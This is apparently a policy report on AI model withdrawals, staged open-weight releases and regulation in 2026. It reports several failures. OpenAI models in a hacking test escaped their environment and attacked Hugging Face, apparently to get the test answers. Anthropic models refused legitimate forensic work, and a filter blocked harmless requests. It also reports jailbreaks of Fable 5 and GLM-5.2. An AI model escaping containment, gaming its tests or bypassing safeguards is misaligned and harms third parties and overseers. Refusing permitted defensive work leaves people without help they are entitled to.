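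The case for two of Amodei's requests to the government depends on whether open-weight models catch up mainly through distillation or through size. If it is mainly distillation, stopping it would lengthen their lag behind closed models by months and give defenders that much longer to prepare. If it is mainly size, controls on chips would matter more, and a crackdown on distillation would mainly protect the closed developers' revenue.

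## Cases of access withdrawn and release delayed

Between April and October 2026, a government order, a set of safety filters and two developers' decisions about publishing weights each kept people from a model they wanted to use.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off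 for everyone but kept its older models available.

Customers who bought Fable 5 through another company also lost access. Vercel suspended the model for everyone on its gateway and told them it didn't know if or when access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

SecureWorld's *Alert* describes how the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited a little longer.

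Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique behind the order more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and the requests it blocks go to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining of weaker help with code and of refusals on basic biology. A business that had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July, even though the model had the same name.

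Outsiders know little about what businesses did during the suspension. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find all software that called the suspended models, disable or reroute it, and check whether any replacement satisfied their regulators and their promises to clients. Businesses may have done something quite different. The easiest replacement was Opus 4.8, which was available through the same account. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have built anything important on it.

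Nearly 150 computer security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter.

### Did customers move to GLM-5.2?

Dataconomy reports that Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after Fable 5's suspension. Z.ai published the weights three days later. The timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that Fable 5's customers moved to a model nobody could switch off. GLM-5.2 rose quickly in OpenRouter's usage charts. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that Z.ai handled about 570 billion tokens a day there in June, a little under a fifth of DeepSeek's 3 trillion.

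But these figures don't show that anyone left Fable 5. Traffic to Chinese open-weight models had been growing fast since March, and a capable, cheap new model would probably have done well that month anyway. To measure the suspension's effect, researchers would have to follow customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and compare them with similar customers who hadn't. If the first group took up GLM-5.2 much faster, the suspension would be the likely reason. Without that comparison, there is no good evidence of a large shift away from Fable 5.

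### The same power, seen from two sides

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The power to withdraw a model is one of the main reasons a government worried about attacks would prefer closed models. After a single letter, what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people lost access within hours to a model suspected of being dangerous. The same letter deprived a manufacturer in Munich of a tool because of where its staff were born, on evidence the manufacturer couldn't see. Withdrawal is useful in an emergency because it is fast and doesn't need the user's consent, but that also means customers can't protect themselves from it.

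Whether the suspension was worthwhile depends on how much danger it removed. Suppose 19 days offline cost customers $500 million, and a serious attack would have cost $50 billion. The suspension would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. Anthropic's tests suggest a much smaller reduction, because every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from another model within minutes.

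Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. SecureWorld reported that David Sacks blamed the company for declining to fix the flaw on the government's terms. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It thinks this order met none of those conditions. Such a law could give customers some warning and a way to appeal, but they would still depend on someone else's decision.

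This withdrawal probably did less harm than others could, because the model was so new and a good substitute stayed on sale. A company that had spent a year fitting its prompts and tests to Fable 5 would have been in much more trouble. One suspension is also not enough to predict how often governments will do this, though it wasn't the only intervention that summer. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards.

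### The investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's investigators lost the help of closed models during an emergency, although those models were still on sale. From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI (2026) concludes that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

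The intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that anyone who reconstructs an attack has to show the model the attacker's real commands and malicious code, which look the same whether a defender or an attacker sends them. The model also can't simply trust a user who claims to be a defender. Soni and Singh report for Reuters that hackers in recent attacks had tricked models by pretending to be defenders.

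The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Agents running the model rebuilt the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. None of that sensitive data left the company.

Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days. SANS, which trains security staff, says timelines that once took three or four days now take about one. If that is right, a company with no usable model would have lost two or three days. That delay matters while an intruder may still hold working passwords, but the investigators could still have done the work.

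The company was also lucky with the timing. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for less than a month, and in May the investigators would have had to use a weaker model. Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Would vetted access have been enough?

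Anthropic already had a way to avoid the refusals, its *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the filters for security professionals who apply and pass its checks. Before October 2026, it covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention an application to the program.

Applying to Anthropic for access during the attack would probably have been too late. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of Monday 13 July and published its first findings that Thursday. Anthropic now aims to send a decision, or a request for more information, within seven business days. Under that target, an application sent on the Monday could have gone unanswered until Wednesday 22 July. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own trusted access programme only after the break-in, and announced this on 21 July.

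Approval in advance would probably have solved most of the problem. The lowest tier of Anthropic's programme now covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Opus and Fable refused. But the programme normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data, so Anthropic would have stored the stolen passwords in the log. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw the access it grants. And a company that needs this access urgently may have an intruder in its systems, who could try to use the company's privileged account too.

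Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, writes for SANS that an exception process is not a fallback. He advises companies to choose an open-weight model and test it before they need it.

A three-day investigation with GLM-5.2 would cost only about 1,700 dollars, using four GB300 chips at the 6 dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier. The model has about 753 billion weights, which take up roughly 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit on those chips with room left for the log. For a small business, having someone who can set the model up quickly is harder than paying for the chips. If the business rents the chips, its data also goes to the company that owns them, though not to the model's developer.

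Hugging Face's experience doesn't support every conclusion people have drawn from it. Sacks argued on X that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is open models, wants all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions. In its own disclosure, the company was more careful and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. An investment analyst quoted by Soni and Singh suggested keeping the safeguards but giving different customers different levels of access, which seems the better lesson as long as defenders can get approval before an attack.

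Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it employs experts in running open-weight models. A hospital in the same position might have needed more time to set up GLM-5.2 than to read the log by hand.

### Eleven days for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios, the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the launch.

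Z.ai sold access to the model from the start, but customers couldn't get a private copy for the first 11 days. During that time, vetted security partners tested the model, and Z.ai could monitor every request and close the account of anyone who misused it.

An 11-day delay before releasing weights is long enough to warn the maintainers of important software but too short for most users to receive a fix. The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model had identified more than 2,400 vulnerabilities by launch. Fixing them all before the weights came out would have required about 220 fixes a day. Landolt and colleagues estimated that a defender with a comparable model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. Commey's head-start formula, with its baseline inputs, gives an 11-day window about a 7% chance of success.

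Z.ai could also have used the time to find out whether the model was too dangerous to publish at all. But before the tests were finished, it had already announced roughly when the weights would come out, so cancelling would have been embarrassing.

Z.ai's model card, published with the weights, doesn't mention any change made to the model during the delay. It lists the same scores that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had reported before the weights came out, including 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. Either the company left the model's hacking ability alone or it didn't repeat the tests. The weights came with a licence that Z.ai had not announced at launch, which requires a security review of the largest hosts. If the company also spent the time training the model to refuse attackers, Anthropic's altered copy suggests that this training could be undone.

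The delay also seems not to have applied to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released Flash's weights under the MIT licence, while the larger model's weights were still to come. In Anthropic's later tests, Flash built a working attack for about 20 dollars.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable hacking models only to organisations that register, and have given no date for a wider release. If Brockman is right about the danger, Z.ai's delay postponed it by less than two weeks.

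A developer gives up very little by delaying a release like this. For 11 days, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to buy it from Z.ai or through a service that Z.ai supplied, so no independent host could undercut the price. Alibaba already releases some models on its own service first, so outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from a commercial one. Z.ai could clear this up by publishing a list of the flaws its partners fixed and the changes it made to the model. Until it does, outsiders can't know whether the delay prevented any attacks.

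### Meta stops publishing, then starts again

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model, and in October it followed with Muse Spark Open.

Suppose a hospital had fine-tuned a Llama model to summarise its doctors' notes. When Meta launched Muse Spark, the hospital would still have had the weights, its fine-tuned version and the right to use both. If it rented machines, it could still have moved its copy to another supplier. In June, users of Fable 5 had no weights to keep or move, and no right to go on using the model.

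The hospital lost the next version and any repairs Meta might have made. If researchers had discovered in May that a hidden instruction in a document could make the model reveal patients' details, the hospital would have had to fix the problem itself, pay someone to do it or stop using the model. Hosts also tend to drop old models once few customers want them, and programmers have less reason to write tools for a model family with no successor.

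Most people who build on open models had moved away from Llama before Meta switched to Muse Spark. Llama's share of new derivative models had already collapsed by March 2026, so the switch can't explain that decline, though it may have confirmed to the remaining developers that they should leave.

The hospital could have moved to Qwen or GLM in April, or waited for Meta. Waiting meant four months without a new open-weight model from its supplier. The hospital would still have had to fine-tune and test again, so staying with Meta would have saved it little work. It would at least have got better licence terms, because Muse Glimmer's licence has none of Llama's conditions on company size, naming or location.

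In April, customers could not have known that Meta would return to open-weight releases, since an open-weight licence doesn't commit the developer to releasing another model. But they had plenty of other open-weight models to choose from. They would have been much worse off if the leading Chinese developers had stopped publishing at the same time, and Meta's case can't show what would happen to the market then.

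### How the failures differ

| Event | How quickly it took effect | Who was affected | What undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Within hours | Every customer, on every cloud | A new agreement and a stricter filter, after 19 days |
| Refusal of forensic work | At once, request by request | Defenders whose work looks like an attack | Another model, or vetted access |
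| Meta's move to a closed model | Over months, as the old model aged | People who build on Llama | New open-weight releases, after four and six months |
| Publication of weights that help attackers | Over days and weeks, as people download them | Potentially anyone an attacker can reach | Nothing can recall the copies |

Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 both had problems with their safeguards in June. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's filter for every user before restoring access, but Z.ai could not repair the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

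Closed models fail abruptly and for everyone at once, but the developer can usually fix the problem. When an open-weight developer stops publishing, customers have time to prepare and can keep using the models they already have. A dangerous open-weight release also takes time to spread, but nobody can reverse it. GLM-5.3's model card shows 410,074 downloads in one month, although downloads only roughly indicate the number of users. By the time of that count, others had published 37 compressed versions of the model.

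Sudden withdrawal and published weights also put different people at risk. When a closed model disappears, its customers suffer first, and they can protect themselves by keeping a tested open-weight model ready. A company that downloads GLM-5.3 gets the full benefit of owning a copy, but the victims of an attack that uses the model may be people who have never used a language model and can't protect themselves by choosing a different supplier. Customers who consider only their own interests will therefore take the risk of sudden withdrawal seriously and mostly ignore the risk that published weights create for everyone else.

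## Official inquiries, laws and proposals

The danger that published weights pose to outsiders is largely a matter for governments, which began to study it seriously in 2023 and 2024. Mostly, one set of authorities examined the safety of open weights and another examined vendor lock-in.

### What the early inquiries found

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported on open weights in July 2024. It drew on more than 300 public comments and on published research, but did not test models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report in January 2025.

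That finding was about the models of 2024, long before GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser attacks. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are roughly the monitoring NTIA had in mind. But NTIA did not specify how capable a model must be before the government should step in, so there is no agreed response to a bad result.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, published a staff report on AI partnerships in January 2025. The FTC had better evidence than NTIA because it could compel companies to answer. The report examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud supplier, but they did not estimate the cost or accuse anyone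 of breaking the law.

The switching costs in the FTC's report fall on AI developers and only indirectly affect customers, such as a hospital that buys Claude. The contracts have also changed since the report. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers, but OpenAI also committed to buying another 250 billion dollars of Microsoft's cloud services.

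Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama) in 2023 and 2024. By April 2024 it had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It worried that these companies could use their control of chips, data and popular products to limit competition. It later decided that it lacked the power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, but it did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

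A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services produced stronger evidence of lock-in. In July 2025 it found that fewer than 1% of British customers changed cloud supplier each year, partly because of technical barriers and fees for moving data out, among other causes. On Vercel's gateway, by contrast, three in four teams moved on from a model within a month of its peak. Customers seem to change models far more readily than they change cloud suppliers.

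### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

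In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it restricts companies with more than a certain number of users or requires some companies to get a separate commercial licence. The licences for Llama and Kimi K3 therefore don't qualify, even though anyone can download the models' weights, but GLM-5.2's MIT licence does.

Developers lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the most heavily trained Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train K3, which has 104 billion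 active weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active weight for each token, so K3 would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand.

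Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and then only for the modification. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning K3 on 300 million tokens, the most O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore dangerous knowledge, would take about 2 × 10²⁰, or roughly one eighteen-thousandth of the threshold. The rule exempts a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes, but also nearly anyone who strips a model's safeguards, though other laws may apply to what they do next.

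Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market can avoid these duties, but the duties then pass to any company that builds the model into a product for that market. Meta's refusal to license Llama 4's multimodal models to companies based in the EU might have this effect. If so, the duties and their cost would fall on a company that did not train the model and may know little about how it was trained.

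### Can a customer take a hosted model elsewhere?

The EU's Data Act has regulated switching between cloud services since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching.

The Act covers services that give customers on-demand access to shared, scalable computing resources. It doesn't mention language models, but its definition is broad enough to include ordinary cloud software, so it probably includes a model that customers use through an API. A court could still decide that a particular service falls outside the definition.

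If the Act applies, the customer can export its inputs, its outputs and other data its use has generated, but not the model or other material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. A company leaving a closed model should therefore get its stored conversations and its agent's memory, but probably not the weights of a version it paid to fine-tune.

The right to export is most valuable to a customer who changes host but keeps the same open-weight model, because changing models requires rewriting and retesting that export cannot replace. In the earlier example, rebuilding an agent's tools and memory cost 54,000 dollars and changing host cost 6,000. If export cut the rebuilding cost to 14,000 dollars, the most the old host could charge would fall from 15,000 to about 11,700 dollars a month.

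The Act also leaves unclear whether customers can use the replies they export for distillation. A European insurer may be entitled to a copy of two years of Claude's replies, but that right doesn't obviously override a contract that forbids training a competing model on them.

### The American position at the end of 2026

An American export rule of January 2025 covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The government rescinded it that May. The next federal attempt, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, provided for classified benchmarks to identify the most capable models and for a voluntary system to review them, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

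Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August and told them it would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the text expressly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

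Outsiders can't check this. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on 10 September. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials were already considering extending the framework to open models, and PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. Because the text is secret, it is hard to tell whether they have been included.

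Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Axios that the exemption could boost Chinese open-source companies. That seems overstated, since Chinese laboratories were unlikely to volunteer for American tests anyway. The government can also test any published model without asking, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But it gives up testing before publication, which is the only time a bad result could prevent a release.

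The US government has considered harsher measures against Chinese models. In 2025 officials discussed letting American companies host them only if the hosts guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios. The Commerce Department also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access unless the government granted a licence. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the department had not done so by mid-October and that the government was relying more on bans on official purchases.

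A bill on open models was introduced in Congress on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to the sponsor's office, in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, data risks and help with weapons, and publish a comparison with American ones. By that account, the bill would not stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model. A comparison that covered switching costs as well as performance would help customers.

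The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would do more for safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would require developers of the largest models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*) treats the reduction of catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. For open weights, this test would raise the same problem as Commey's model, because the answer would depend mostly on the number assigned to a pandemic.

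Neither bill is likely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

### China's draft controls

China's government is best placed to stop the release of a Chinese model. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of large models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it met any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, meets the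 second.

The proposal does not cover technology that is already public, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which still described the proposal as a draft on 3 December. The K3 file that people have already downloaded would not need a licence. ChinaTalk points out that the proposal gives developers a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules take effect, or to build them with just under two trillion weights.

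The licences might prove a formality. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reports in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the ministry has proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, but the proposal is not yet in force. In the meantime, a duty to register exports applies, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls its scope unsettled.

Developers have reacted anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba also had commercial reasons to withhold them.

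*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the restrictions would not cover access through an API or website. If regulators refused licences, foreign customers could still use new Chinese models through their developers, but could not run the models themselves or choose another host. This would be safer in one respect, because developers could monitor use, but it would bring back the lock-in that open weights had removed.

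### Five designs and their costs

No government has adopted all of the main proposals, and they would affect different people:

| Design | Who pays | What it can't reach | Effect on safety | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests of capable models | Developers, and taxpayers if the state runs the tests | Copies already downloaded; developers abroad that don't need the market | Can stop a dangerous release in time | Favours closed models if people can easily remove safeguards |
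| Staged release | Customers and hosts who wait for the weights | Attackers who have a substitute; foreign developers that publish at once | Gives defenders time to repair software | Small, but grows with the delay |
| Duties on hosts | Hosts, and then their customers | Private copies; hosts abroad | Catches casual misuse, even of foreign models | Burdens small hosts most |
| Portability rules | Hosts and closed developers | Retesting; the weights of closed models | Little direct effect | Makes changing host cheaper |
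| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Developers that take the deal | Developers that refuse it; foreign releases | Better cooperation on threats, but more weights in circulation | More hosts and rivals, with some risk of collusion |

### Testing, with or without a delay

Of Amodei's five requests, only the third, mandatory testing, could keep a dangerous model from being published. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports including open models in the review. It calls a ban on them a terrible idea but says this doesn't exempt their developers from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

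The best objection to a domestic testing requirement is that it would not bind foreign developers. Amazon would have to test Ergo, while Moonshot could publish a stronger model from Beijing without testing it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and let other countries lead in open models.

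One reply is to judge open models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of models already available. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability, so it would probably pass unless it were unusually good at something dangerous. But the least careful foreign developer would determine how strict the test was, and the test would most restrict an American company whose open model took the lead. That restriction might be appropriate, since nobody could yet get the same capability elsewhere.

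Some Chinese developers may also accept stricter tests. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.AI and Concordia AI adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that warn of them, and want open-weight developers to act on warnings earlier than closed-weight developers. The framework is voluntary, and a developer gives up much less by signing it than by cancelling a release.

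Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects for a different reason. According to The Straits Times, he thinks any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of being completed. This is a good reason not to write particular benchmarks into law. A law could require tests and let the testers change them, much as the June order leaves the benchmarks to officials.

Staged release is easier to combine with competition because everyone eventually gets the weights. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House draft from June would have partly moved towards staged release by requiring AI companies to give open-source programmers access to models that find and fix flaws. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, a three-month head start succeeds only 42% of the time, so a delay is not a substitute for testing.

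Critics can fairly object that a developer could use the delay to keep rival hosts out, and could choose its best customers as the "defenders". Announcing an end date in advance would limit the first problem, as long as the developer could still cancel the release after a bad test. An outside body could limit the second by choosing who gets early access, starting with the people who maintain widely used software.

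### Hosts, and the right to leave them

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. Hosts do have an advantage over developers of open weights, because they can see requests and close accounts. A duty on American hosts to act against misuse would also cover K3 and GLM-5.3, even if their developers objected.

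Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export law can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if it is applied at the right points. Downloads are a poor choice because, according to Just Security, requiring developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Hosting companies are better placed to check identities because they already have customers who pay by card.

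Cost is the main difficulty. If monitoring and legal work cost every host two million dollars a year, a host with sales of 20 million would lose a tenth of its revenue, and one with sales of two billion a thousandth. Liability for every breach, which officials discussed in 2025, would be worse, because only a very large company could bear the risk. The number of providers offering K3 on OpenRouter might fall from 20 to a handful, which would remove much of the protection against lock-in. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by requiring hosts only to keep records, act on credible warnings and check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts. A gang that rents eight chips and runs its own copy of the model would still escape scrutiny unless the same checks applied to companies that rent out chips.

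Portability rules, by contrast, do little for safety beyond letting customers leave a host they no longer trust, and their benefits go to existing customers. Hosts could object that agents are changing too quickly for a common format, and that a standard set in 2027 would hold back better designs. A rule could avoid this by requiring only a complete, documented export. The documentation would make it much easier to write software that converts the export into another format.

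### Antitrust protection in return for weights

Leading American developers want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without the risk of antitrust suits. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes limiting this protection to developers that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

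The schedule is the most original part of the proposal. The institute, a conservative think tank, thinks businesses build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs that they can't plan around. Meta's customers had this problem in 2026. A binding schedule would give businesses a successor model, which an open-weight licence does not promise.

The institute concedes that the models would have to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish and pose no threat to the developers' intellectual property, and it says the range of models that could meet all three conditions is narrow. For general ability, that range is very narrow at present, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the closed models on sale, and an American model released after a one-year delay would be far behind it. A shorter delay would cost the developer more and leave less time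 for evaluation.

American models might not need to win on ability alone, though. The institute cites CAISI's 2025 finding that OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. A bank might accept a somewhat weaker model to get that resistance.

The protection itself is the bigger worry, because companies that meet to discuss distillation could also agree on which customers to refuse or how much to charge. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on language models at the end of 2025. Congress could limit the protection to sharing technical evidence of attacks and let antitrust officials attend the meetings. The scheduled releases would also put downward pressure on prices.

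The deal is also voluntary, so a developer would accept it only if cooperation were worth more than the sales it lost by publishing its weights. The company with the best model would usually lose the most. The developers most willing to join would be those whose weights customers needed least, unless Congress made the protection valuable enough to attract the leading company.
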